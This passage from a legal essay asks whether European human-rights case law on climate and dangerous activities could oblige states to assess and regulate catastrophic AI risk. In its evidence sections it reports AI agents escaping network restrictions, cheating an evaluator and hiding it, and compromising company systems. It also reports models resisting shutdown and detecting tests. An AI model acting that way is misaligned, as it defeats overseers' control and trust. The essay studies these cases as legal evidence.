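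The duty to assess a dangerous activity in advance is better read as coming from the older cases, and most of the minimum contents of an assessment for oil and gas as coming from the climate rules. A claimant in an AI case would therefore cite *Tătar* for the duty and *Greenpeace Nordic* for what a proper assessment involves. She should not expect to rely on *Greenpeace Nordic* for standing, because the two organisations in that case had standing under the climate test, which the Chamber in *Cannavacciuolo* refused to apply to toxic waste. Under the older rules she would have to complain as an individual, and the government would cite the nuclear cases against her.

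It would help an applicant to ask for a risk assessment rather than an order to stop a training run. To get the order, she must argue that disaster is likely enough to justify it, but she can ask for an assessment because nobody knows how likely disaster is. The applicants in *Athanassoglou* made a similar argument about access to a court and lost. In *Hardy and Maile* and *Greenpeace Nordic*, however, the Court accepted that a potential risk was enough reason to examine the state's procedure under Article 8.

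### Assessing a training run in advance

Suppose a developer asks a government for permission to train a model more capable than any existing one. Under a duty like the one in *Greenpeace Nordic*, the government would have to make sure that someone competent first estimated what the model might be able to do, such as helping an attacker break into a power grid or design a pathogen. The assessment would also have to consider whether the developer could detect and stop harmful behaviour by the model, and whether thieves could copy the model. Good faith would rule out a report written to justify a decision already made. The public would need enough information to comment before training began, although the state could presumably withhold details that would help an attacker.

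The developer would probably answer that nobody can fully assess a model that does not yet exist. Norway made a similar argument about undiscovered oil and was allowed to postpone the full assessment. By analogy, a government might require a rough assessment before training and a thorough one before release.

The analogy with oil fails on timing, because a trained model can do harm before its release, for example if someone steals it or the company loses control of it while relying on it internally. Undiscovered oil contributes to warming only once someone extracts and burns it. A claimant could therefore argue that the thorough assessment must come earlier for AI than for oil, at the latest before the developer gives the model access to important systems.

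Norway also won because its government still had to approve production. A state that allowed training and had no power to block release could not use this defence, since it would have no later stage at which to correct the omission. Norwegian law also lets the ministry waive the assessment for some projects, and the Chamber warned that widespread waivers could "completely undermine" the assessment's purpose. An AI law that exempted modified versions of existing models could have the same effect if developers reached dangerous capabilities through a series of modifications.

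Many states, however, have no authorisation step for AI at all. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not make them wait for a permit before training. Where a developer needs no permission, there is no decision before which the state must carry out the assessment. A claimant in such a state would have to go back to *Öneryıldız* and argue that the lack of any licensing system is itself the breach. (If no developer trains models there, she would also have to show that a licensing system would make a difference.)

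The Court would have good reason to accept her argument, because otherwise a state could escape the duty to assess dangerous activities by never requiring permission for them. But it would probably not order a licensing system. In *Athanassoglou* it left the choice of regulatory scheme to each state, and in *Greenpeace Nordic* it allowed states a wide margin of appreciation in choosing the means. A state could perhaps comply by requiring developers to notify it of large training runs, having independent experts examine those runs, and keeping a power to intervene.

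Even a full licensing system would not guarantee the outcome she wants. The government might commission an honest assessment, publish it, consult the public and still allow the training run, and it would probably have met its duty to assess. She would then have to show that the decision itself failed to protect her life, which would again require evidence of how probable the catastrophe is.

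## Whether AI risk has the scientific agreement the Court relied on

No government disputed the science in the Swiss climate case, so the European Court of Human Rights did not have to weigh rival estimates of the danger. A government sued over AI risk would have much more to dispute. Scientific bodies now describe catastrophic harm from AI as possible, but experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

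### How the Court dealt with the climate evidence

The European Court of Human Rights usually requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but it applies this standard more flexibly than criminal courts do. In paragraph 427 of the climate judgment, the Court repeated the rule from *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005), a case about pollution from a steelworks. An applicant can meet the standard with several strong and consistent inferences, or with presumptions of fact that nobody rebuts. The Court also considers how hard the evidence is to obtain, and it does not require the applicant to prove everything herself when only the government has the information that would settle the matter.

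This flexibility would help an AI claimant less than it helps someone living beside a state-inspected factory. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. A court can draw conclusions from a government's refusal to hand over a document, but not if the government never had it. The claimant would have to rely instead on the argument from *Öneryıldız* that the authorities ought to have known.

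National judges would hear the scientific evidence first. Under paragraph 430, they are generally responsible for establishing the facts, and the Court departs from their findings only when the circumstances make this unavoidable. If a French judge found that the danger from AI was real, the claimant would be in a strong position in Strasbourg, but a finding that the experts were too divided to say would be hard to overturn.

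The Court relied mainly on the IPCC for the climate science. In paragraph 429, it described the IPCC as an intergovernmental body of independent experts with a rigorous method for choosing literature, reviewing and approving reports, and correcting errors. In paragraphs 432 and 433, it added that neither Switzerland nor any intervening government had challenged the IPCC's findings. Those findings matched what states had accepted in their climate commitments, and many of the scientists who intervened agreed with them. It is hard to say how much weight the Court would have given the IPCC's method if a government had produced serious scientists who disagreed.

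In paragraph 436, the Court took it as a fact that there were "sufficiently reliable indications" of the following:

1. Human-caused climate change exists.
2. It seriously threatens Convention rights, now and in the future.
3. States are aware of it and capable of taking effective measures.
4. The risks are projected to be lower if warming stays within 1.5°C and states act urgently.
5. Current global efforts are not enough to meet that limit.

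Although the Court did not offer these findings as a test for other dangers, a court that wanted to extend the climate reasoning to AI would need similar ones. It would first look for a body it could trust as the Court in KlimaSeniorinnen trusted the IPCC.

### The closest equivalents of the IPCC

Two bodies now assess AI for governments. The countries that attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the first, which produces the International AI Safety Report. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), summarises the evidence on the abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the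 text.

The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel described its preliminary report, published in July, as a "broad consensus" and said members need not endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Twelve members come from Council of Europe countries, but all 40 serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not commit any government.

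IPCC reports have a large advantage as evidence because governments approve each report's summary line by line. A state that disputes a finding in court may therefore be disputing something it accepted earlier. The UN does not review or approve the findings of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). This protects the panel's independence but leaves governments freer to disagree with its findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and lose authority when the two are out of balance.

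The AI bodies are also young. The IPCC dates from 1988 and had completed six rounds of assessment before the Court relied on it. The UN panel wrote its first report within five months of being appointed, and its first thematic brief was released in September 2026 in an unedited version. The two bodies are not fully separate either. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the safety report for several of its main points. A government's lawyer could fairly question whether they provide two independent confirmations.

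A court could still use the reports. The Court relied on international bodies before it used the IPCC, and in *Tătar*, the Romanian gold mine case, it drew on a United Nations study of a single accident. The two AI reports would therefore carry weight, but how much they help a claimant depends on what they found.

### What researchers have observed

The Court's first finding, that climate change exists, concerns a middle step in the chain from emissions to injury. The AI counterpart should also be a middle step, namely that developers are building systems with dangerous abilities and cannot reliably keep them within their instructions. A claimant would be better off arguing this, because she cannot show that an AI catastrophe exists.

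The evidence on AI abilities is clearest for hacking. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that within a few weeks of testing in 2026, preview versions of advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed data packets. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software flaw, the best models scored 83.1%, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

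A government could hardly deny these results, but it could point out that defenders benefit from the same ability. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, largely because AI models helped find them. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. The panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop them, but says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of this risk.

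The evidence on control comes from laboratories, where AI systems have disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and more recently from a real incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies and on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

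In Bengio's interpretation of this incident, three conditions for losing control came together in a real system rather than a laboratory: a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result because the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules. They also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives, since it is only plausible text that a model generated from its training and its input.

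The panel gave the critics some support. It said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it considered it more serious that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals.

The disagreement matters less in court than it might seem, because the claimant could use either explanation. If the agents pursued goals of their own, the incident is evidence that developers cannot yet control what they build. If OpenAI was careless, a private company conducted a risky activity badly, and the older case law requires states to regulate such activities. Carelessness would make the claimant's case about the incident easier but her case about catastrophe harder, because better security might then remove most of the danger.

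Either way, a court could probably accept a modest form of the first finding, that advanced AI systems have dangerous abilities, that they sometimes act against instructions, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. The evidence would not support a finding that an AI catastrophe is already under way, as global warming is.

### Agreement on the possibility, disagreement on the odds

Experts agree much more about whether AI could cause a catastrophe than about how likely one is. The UN panel wrote in July that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that Bengio said on the day of publication that science could not guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Both statements are about possibility.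 Nobody can guarantee that a dam is safe either, so the lack of a guarantee tells us very little about how likely a catastrophe is.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the most severe AI risks are. The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because of its potential severity, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Opinion still varied widely a year later, although current systems might already show early signs of the abilities involved, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The UN panel's September brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, also found experts divided on outcomes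 such as human extinction and stated that "no reliable estimate" of their likelihood is available.

A claimant might try to fill this gap with surveys. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes one by MIT researchers, which asked experts about the likelihood and severity of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They put the probability for AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, assuming companies and other organisations continue on their present course.

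A good cross-examination would discredit these numbers, because the survey defined catastrophe too broadly. It counted any outcome that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had intangible effects on the scale of a civilisation. A single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. A respondent could therefore have given a 10% chance of catastrophe while thinking of a very expensive cyberattack rather than mass death.

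The figures are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be at most 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15%, so the experts would be predicting at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. The categories overlap a great deal, so the actual implied probability is lower, but a judge could not tell from the published figures how much lower.

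Estimates of the odds of outright doom are even less firm. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine them, and the estimates depend on whom one asks. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the odds at 99% or more. Some people who quote such figures mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

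Critics conclude that such estimates are opinions that nobody can check against a record of past events. A weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on hundreds of days, and anyone can check how often it rained on those days. Nobody can check predictions of human extinction this way. Researchers in the field also treat the measurement problem as unsolved: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among the subjects that still need research.

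A claimant can reasonably point out that the Court asked only for "sufficiently reliable indications". In paragraph 438 it required evidence of a risk above "a certain threshold", but it did not express that threshold as a probability or estimate the chance that climate change would injure any of the four women. It also relied on model projections when it found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would lower the risks.

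But nobody contested the evidence in KlimaSeniorinnen, so the Court did not have to decide whether indications are still sufficiently reliable when half the experts reject them. Scientists can also compare earlier climate projections with decades of temperature readings.

The claimant also replies that measured abilities are observations, and that the companies themselves admit the danger. The first reply is right about the hacking results, which involve no guesswork about the future. But those results show only that the ability exists, and a court would still need some reason to think that someone will use it to kill on a large scale.

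Statements at the UN Security Council support the second reply. On 23 September 2026, the heads of AI companies addressed the Council about losing control of AI. Bengio told the same meeting that the companies admit catastrophic risks, and he called for a licensing system for frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Courts usually take an admission seriously when it hurts the person who makes it. Tucker and colleagues doubt that this one hurts the companies, because reports of startling behaviour can also advertise how powerful a model is.

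Companies' actions are better evidence than their executives' statements. Some companies have restricted the release of models that exceeded the companies' own risk thresholds, which presumably costs them sales. The claimant should therefore rely on test results, incidents and restricted releases, and either omit the surveys or use them only to show that concern is widespread among experts.

### Whether AI threatens rights now

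The Court's second finding covered both present and future harm. For climate change, evidence of present harm was also evidence about future harm, because the heat that confined Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon to her home is an early stage of the process that will produce worse heat later.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI documents harms that AI already causes, including sexual images of children made with AI, cyberattacks by criminals who use it, and chatbots that have reinforced users' suicidal thoughts, in some cases before a death. Several of these harms fall within Article 2 or 8. But most of them are not early stages of a catastrophe. Ending the abuse of children's images, for example, would not change the risk of losing control of an advanced model.

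A claimant could argue that some of the harms have a common cause. The panel classes both loss of control and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, as failures of alignment, in which a model's behaviour diverges from what people intend. On this view, the chatbot that encouraged a teenager to kill himself and the agents that broke into Hugging Face both reflect an inability to make models behave as intended. The argument has some force, but a judge could accept it and still doubt that the problem will grow from individual tragedies to mass death.

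In the climate case, the Court also relied on wide recognition, including by other courts, that climate change affects human rights. For AI, such recognition is mainly political. National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon's *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026) linked the UN panel's warning to human rights soon after the September brief, and the UN's human rights chief had spoken of existential risk earlier that month. However, the panel's own chapter on human rights deals mostly with manipulation, surveillance, discrimination and access to justice, while loss of control is covered in its chapter on security. A government could use this to argue that even the experts see catastrophic risk as a matter of security policy. The better answer is that the right to life does not depend on which chapter of a report covers the risk.

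### What states know and what they can do

The finding that states are aware of the risk is the easiest to carry over to AI. At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, recognised that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Ministers discussed the latest safety report with Bengio and the director of the UK's AI Security Institute on 20 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "We can no longer say we did not know" when the UN panel published its report in July (UN News, 2026).

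These statements would make it very hard for a European government to plead ignorance. But they prove only that it knew of a possible danger, and Bengio himself acknowledged deep uncertainty at the February session. In *Öneryıldız* the authorities had an expert report about one rubbish tip and the people living around it, which is much more specific than a general warning about a technology.

It is more doubtful whether states can do anything effective, and the UN panel's report supports the government on this point. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, and that most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. A small European state could cite these findings almost word for word in its defence. The claimant would answer that a state without the expertise should hire experts.

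It is also unclear which measures against AI risk work, whereas the physics of climate change leaves no doubt that cutting emissions reduces warming. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary commitments, and found little evidence of how well they work. A ban on training more capable models would prevent the harm those models might do, but it would be the most expensive option and the one a court is least likely to require. For intermediate measures such as safety tests and incident reports, the panel can cite experience from aviation and medicine, but it doubts these will be enough as AI agents become more capable.

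Even tests have an unusual weakness, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. A government could therefore question laboratory results that show dangerous behaviour, and a claimant could question results that show none.

### Efforts that fall short of an unstated limit

The last two findings in paragraph 436 depend on each other. The Court could say that global efforts were insufficient because there was an agreed limit of 1.5°C to compare them with. The AI claimant has almost nothing to offer on the fourth finding, because no scientific body has identified a level of ability, computing power or anything else below which AI is known to be acceptably safe. Some developers have set their own risk thresholds, but the UN panel points out that nobody outside the companies verifies them to a common standard.

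An applicant in an AI case would have more evidence for the Court's fifth finding, that current global efforts are insufficient. The 2026 safety report concluded that existing safety practices cannot keep up with AI development, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The UN panel found that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents, and that the institutions needed for independent assessment are still at an early stage. A study the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

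On this evidence, a court could accept that the gap between AI's abilities and its safeguards is widening, but it could not say how wide a gap is too wide. A government could reply that it is closing the gap through the EU's AI Act and similar laws, and the court would lack the kind of number that let the Court test such a reply in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

### What a government could credibly contest

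A government would lose credibility with the judges if it denied that AI can find serious software flaws or that agents have broken out of their test environments. It would do better to accept that a catastrophe is possible and argue that the claimant has not shown a risk high enough to create a duty. Its best evidence would be that the UN panel declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

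A government could also challenge the reports' standing by comparing them with the IPCC's. Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel's lack of transparency, and think companies' liability for misconduct is reason enough to act, without relying on a scientifically contested story about catastrophe. But a government that quoted them on extinction would soon have to explain what it was doing about corporate misconduct, because their remedy is to hold AI companies responsible.

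The government's strongest argument would be that experts disagree. In the Tahiti nuclear case, the European Commission of Human Rights refused to decide between conflicting scientific reports, and the applicants lost. The Court did not face that choice in the climate case because it could rely on the IPCC's findings. If an AI claimant asked judges to decide whether the true probability of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, they might well refuse, as the Commission did.

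She could avoid this by asking the judges to find that nobody knows the probability, which the experts do agree on. The UN panel said that it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. A court could adopt that position without taking sides in the scientific dispute. The legal question would then be what a state must do about a grave danger of unknown probability, and the precautionary principle gives her some support on that question.

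The climate judgment gives a partial answer in paragraph 438, which says that what a state must do to protect people depends on how seriously their rights are affected and how heavily the duty would burden the state. It seems to follow that weaker evidence could justify a light duty, such as paying for an independent assessment of the largest models, while a ban on training them would need much stronger evidence.

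This would also be a sensible response to what the panel calls the evidence dilemma, that proof of AI's dangers may arrive too late to act on. The IPCC had been working for 36 years when the Court relied on its findings, and in that time climate harm grew gradually enough to measure. A loss of control over AI might come without comparable warning.

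## Causation when many actors contribute to the risk

Even if a court accepts that AI could kill a great many people, the claimant must still connect that danger to something her own government failed to do, even though most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Switzerland made a similar argument in the climate case, saying that its share of global emissions was too small to matter. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that argument for reasons that depend only partly on climate change.

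### The four links

In paragraph 425 of the climate judgment, the European Court of Human Rights divided the question of causation into four links:

1. Greenhouse gas emissions cause climate change, which is a matter for science.
2. Climate change harms people, or puts them at risk, in ways that Convention rights cover. This is a legal question about how far those rights reach.
3. The state's acts or omissions contribute to the harm, or the risk of harm, that particular people face.
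4. The state bears responsibility for that harm even though many others contribute to it.

According to Stoyanova, the Court had never before devoted whole sections of a judgment to causation. It had seldom needed to, because the source of the pollution was obvious in a typical case.

For AI, the scientific dispute about whether the danger is real concerns the first link. The second link is easier to establish than it was for climate change, since nobody doubts that the right to life covers death from an engineered disease. The claimant would have the most difficulty establishing the third and fourth links.

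### Why the Court did not require but-for causation

The association could hardly have won under a but-for test. Ruth Schaub, one of its members, would almost certainly have collapsed in her doctor's waiting room in August 2015 even if Switzerland had met all its climate targets. In paragraph 439 the Court acknowledged that the causal link was tenuous, but it described the state's duty as a duty to reduce risk, so that neglecting it makes the risk worse. It concluded that a strict but-for requirement could not determine who is a victim or what the state must do.

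The Court presented its rejection of a but-for test as an adaptation to climate change. Stoyanova finds that surprising, because the Court has never required but-for causation in cases about positive obligations, and explicitly rejected it in *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* in 2002. An AI claimant can therefore rely on the ordinary rule without asking for an exception. But that rule doesn't specify how much difference the missing measure must have been capable of making.

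### A test from an Irish school

In paragraph 444, the European Court of Human Rights applied the real-prospect test to harms with many contributors. A state is responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that could have had a "real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". The first authority the Court cited was its own judgment in *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), a child abuse case that took the test from *E. and Others*.

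Louise O'Keeffe was nine in 1973, when the principal of her school in Dunderrow sexually assaulted her about twenty times over about six months. Ireland funded such schools and set the curriculum but left churches to run them. In 1971 someone had complained about the principal to the school's manager, a local priest, who did not tell any state authority. The Court accepted that the state neither knew nor ought to have known that the principal was a danger to her.

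The Court still found a breach of Article 3, which prohibits inhuman and degrading treatment. Ireland knew from its own prosecutions that adults were abusing children, yet it had handed most primary schools to private managers without any effective way for the state to learn of abuse. School inspectors checked the teaching, and official guidance directed parents to take complaints to the manager. The Court thought that proper action on the 1971 complaint could reasonably have been expected to prevent O'Keeffe's abuse two years later.

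*O'Keeffe* is a better precedent than the climate judgment for a claim that a government should have required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. In that case, private bodies ran the activity, the state knew of the general danger, and warnings reached the people in charge but did not reach the state. A claimant relying on it would not have to show that officials knew about a particular model.

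But *O'Keeffe* involved one offender, one school and one state, and a reporting rule made in Dublin would have applied directly to the school in Dunderrow. The judgment does not address cases where most of the offenders are beyond the government's reach.

### A drop in the ocean

National courts had already rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter. In 2019, in a case brought by the environmental organisation Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court held that Articles 2 and 8 require the Netherlands to do "its part", however small its effect on the global total. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2021 that the state could not evade its responsibility by pointing to emissions elsewhere.

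In paragraphs 442 to 444, the European Court of Human Rights gave three reasons for rejecting the argument that a single state can do too little to affect climate change. First, the climate treaties make each state responsible for acting according to its own capabilities, whatever other states do. Second, under the Court's case law, each state is accountable for its own part when several contribute to a breach. Third, the Court does not require certainty that a state's action would have changed the result, only a real prospect that it would have done so or reduced the harm.

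Only the reason based on treaties is specific to climate change. The rule on cases involving several states is general, and the Court cited *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), in which Belgium had sent an Afghan asylum seeker to Greece, where the authorities held him in degrading conditions. An AI claimant could cite this case too, but it is not a close parallel. Either state alone could have protected the man, Belgium by keeping him and Greece by treating him decently, whereas Switzerland alone cannot stop a heatwave.

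*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* therefore accuses the Court of having "creatively re-interpreted" the real-prospect test. Switzerland could have complied fully without materially changing the applicants' circumstances. A rough calculation supports this. The IPCC estimates quoted by Winter imply that the carbon budget for an even chance of staying within 2°C of warming is about 850 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide larger than the budget for 1.5°C. On that basis, if Switzerland avoided 100 million tonnes, roughly three years of its emissions, the world would be about 0.00006°C cooler, which seems too little to offer a real prospect of relieving anyone's asthma.

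In a post on Verfassungsblog, Stoyanova argues that the test is about whether a particular measure would have helped and has nothing to do with a state's share of responsibility. Stoyanova adds that the earlier cases using the test did not involve large numbers of contributors. The Court did not return to the test when it found that Switzerland had breached Article 8.

The best reply relies on shared responsibility. Winter observes that it would be excessive to hold one state liable for what all states have done together, but that no state can escape liability by assigning responsibility to the whole community of states. It is sensible to hold each state responsible for its share. It would take more than a thousand countries with Switzerland's emissions to produce the world's total, and every one of them could use the Swiss argument if it were sound.

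The critics seem right about the real-prospect test, which adds rather little support for the judgment. The reply still seems right about the result, because the principle that each state is responsible for its share of the danger supports it. A claimant in an AI case can rely on that principle only if her state has such a share.

### Tonnes and probabilities

Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to warming, wherever it comes from. A sudden AI catastrophe would be different, because one system might cause it alone. If a single company lost control of a model and it killed millions of people, its competitors' models would have added nothing to the death toll. But before the catastrophe, each developer adds to the probability that one will happen.

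(If people lost control gradually, as thousands of organisations handed decisions to AI, the harm would build up more like carbon dioxide, and the Court's climate reasoning would fit it better.)

Suppose five frontier developers each carry an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). If a state hosts one of these developers and halves that developer's risk to 1% by requiring better testing and security, the total risk falls to about 8.7%.

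| Invented scenario | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 9.6% |
| The host state halves its developer's risk | 8.7% |
| The same, but one rival speeds up and its risk rises to 3% | 9.6% |
| The same, and all four other developers adopt the safer methods | 4.9% |
| A state with no developer passes the same law at home | 9.6% |
| A market rule cuts the risk of all five developers by a tenth | 8.7% |

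The host state is in a much stronger position to reduce the danger than Switzerland was. Switzerland produces less than a thousandth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, whereas the host state can remove nearly a tenth of the total risk with one set of rules. At these low probabilities, risks can be added almost as tonnes of emissions can. Five risks of 2% combine to about 10%, so a court could speak of each developer's share without much distortion. The Court rejected the drop-in-the-ocean argument for Switzerland, so it should have little trouble rejecting it for a state that hosts a leading developer.

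The benefit of regulating one developer depends heavily on how its rivals respond. If the safety rules slow that developer and one competitor cuts corners to get ahead, a one-percentage-point increase in the competitor's risk cancels the whole gain. The same happens if the risk from each of the four rivals rises only slightly, from 2% to 2.25%. Emissions can also move abroad when one country tightens its rules, but Switzerland is so small that its rules are unlikely to make other countries burn much more coal. Rules on one AI developer are more likely to change its rivals' behavior, because AI developers watch one another closely.

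A claimant could answer with paragraph 442, where the Court said a state's duty depends on its own capabilities and not on what others do. But the Court based this on the climate treaties, and AI has no equivalent treaties. The real-prospect test also depends on a measure's effect, and a measure that merely shifts work to a less careful company has none. A government should probably win if it has good evidence that this would happen, but it should not win on speculation alone, because the test doesn't require the claimant to prove that the measure would succeed. Other developers might copy the safer methods, especially if these turn out to be cheap, and total risk would then fall by almost half.

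### How large a prospect is real

The Court has never attached a number to the phrase "real prospect". In the example, the host state's measure can be described by three quite different numbers, all of them correct:

- Starting from today, there is about a 0.9% chance that the measure prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.
- If a catastrophe is going to happen unless the state acts, there is about a one in ten chance that the measure prevents it.
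- If the state's own developer is going to cause the catastrophe, the chance is one in two.

In *O'Keeffe* the harm had already happened and the abuser was known. The Court therefore asked the question that produces the last figure, not how likely it had been in 1971 that an Irish child would suffer abuse that a reporting system would have stopped. A claimant who survives an AI catastrophe could ask for the same treatment if the developer responsible was in her country.

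Before any catastrophe, when nobody knows which developer will cause it, the claimant should argue for the middle figure. The government will prefer the 0.9%. The claimant's argument is stronger. Under the real-prospect test, the Court assumes the harm and considers what the measure would have done about it. The Court decides separately whether the harm is likely enough to require action at all, using the threshold of risk in paragraph 438. Using the smaller figure would therefore count the improbability of the catastrophe against her twice.

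However, a claimant who argues that almost any developer will probably destroy the world may find the danger easier to prove, but she will have more trouble proving that her own government could do anything about it. If each of the five developers carried a 50% risk, the total would be about 97%, and halving one developer's risk would lower it only to about 95%. The chance that the measure prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen would drop from one in ten to about one in sixty.

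The example also assumes that the developers' risks are independent, but they might not be, since companies use similar methods and could share the same undiscovered flaw. In the extreme case, all five share a flaw that has a 2% chance of being disastrous, so either every developer causes a catastrophe or none does. The total risk is then only 2%, and making one developer safe doesn't reduce it because the other four would still cause the disaster. The host state would be back in Switzerland's position, or a worse one, since even a small cut in emissions reduces warming slightly.

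### The limits of territory

The example shows why a claimant would want to sue the states that host developers, even if she lives elsewhere. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled this out in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) explains that six young people from Portugal had complained about heatwaves and wildfires, which they attributed to the emissions of all the states they sued.

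The Court accepted that states control the emissions from their territory, that these emissions harm people abroad who have no vote there, and that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind". It then held that none of this could create jurisdiction over those people. A state has jurisdiction over people abroad only in exceptional cases, typically when it controls the territory where they live or the people themselves. The applicants had proposed that control over their "Convention interests" should be enough, but the Court replied that this would turn the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty". A commentary on Verfassungsblog called the outcome predictable from the earlier case law.

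An AI claimant should therefore not expect the scale of the danger to help her sue a foreign state. The applicants also argued that suing Portugal alone would achieve little, and the Court answered that each state is accountable for its own share, so there was no risk of a gap in protection. This is reasonable for climate change, because every state in Europe produces emissions and can cut them. It is much less convincing for AI. A state without a frontier developer has hardly any share to account for, and the two countries with most of the developers are outside the Convention, so there would be a gap in protection.

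Winter criticises the decision and would base jurisdiction on a state's power to intervene in the cause of the harm, as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child have done. To prevent unlimited claims, Winter suggests criteria such as that the harm is catastrophic and that the people affected cannot escape it. A loss of control over AI would meet both. But the Strasbourg court considered the approach of those two bodies and declined to follow it, so Winter is arguing for a change in the law.

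*Duarte Agostinho* restricts where the victim may be, but gives less guidance on where the danger may come from. A woman in Lyon is within France's jurisdiction even if the AI model that endangers her is in California. The climate judgment offers a parallel in its treatment of "embedded emissions", which are released abroad when foreign factories make goods for Swiss consumers. On Winter's reading of paragraph 287, a state can be answerable for these emissions as far as they affect people living in that state. By analogy, France could owe its residents a duty concerning foreign AI models that it allows companies to sell in France. It remains to be shown that France could do something useful about them.

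### What a European state can do

Domestic laboratories are the clearest case. Google DeepMind is based in London, although its parent company is American, and Mistral AI is based in Paris. The United Kingdom and France can inspect such companies and require precautions before a large training run. For a laboratory at the frontier, the state is in roughly the same position as the host in the example, so the real-prospect test should not be a serious obstacle. The government's best reply would be that the company could move the work abroad.

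Most European states would have to rely on access to their market to influence developers. As the table shows, cutting the risk from each of the five developers by a tenth achieves as much as halving the risk from one. The European Union's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the European Commission can fine them or require them to withdraw a model. Developers may prefer to use the same safety procedures worldwide, in which case a European rule would also improve safety in California.

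But market access has little effect on what happens before a model is on sale. A company could lose control of a model that it uses only internally, and a developer that sells nothing in Europe can ignore European rules. Some companies might withhold their best models from European customers and carry on as before. Market rules are therefore more likely to reduce misuse by customers than to prevent a disaster inside a laboratory.

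France would also argue that it cannot amend the AI Act alone, and a claimant cannot sue the European Union in Strasbourg because the EU has not joined the Convention. The Court held in *Matthews v. the United Kingdom* (1999), a case about voting in European elections, that states remain responsible for Convention rights after transferring powers to the EU. France therefore could not disclaim responsibility on that ground, but in practice it would have only one government's vote in Brussels.

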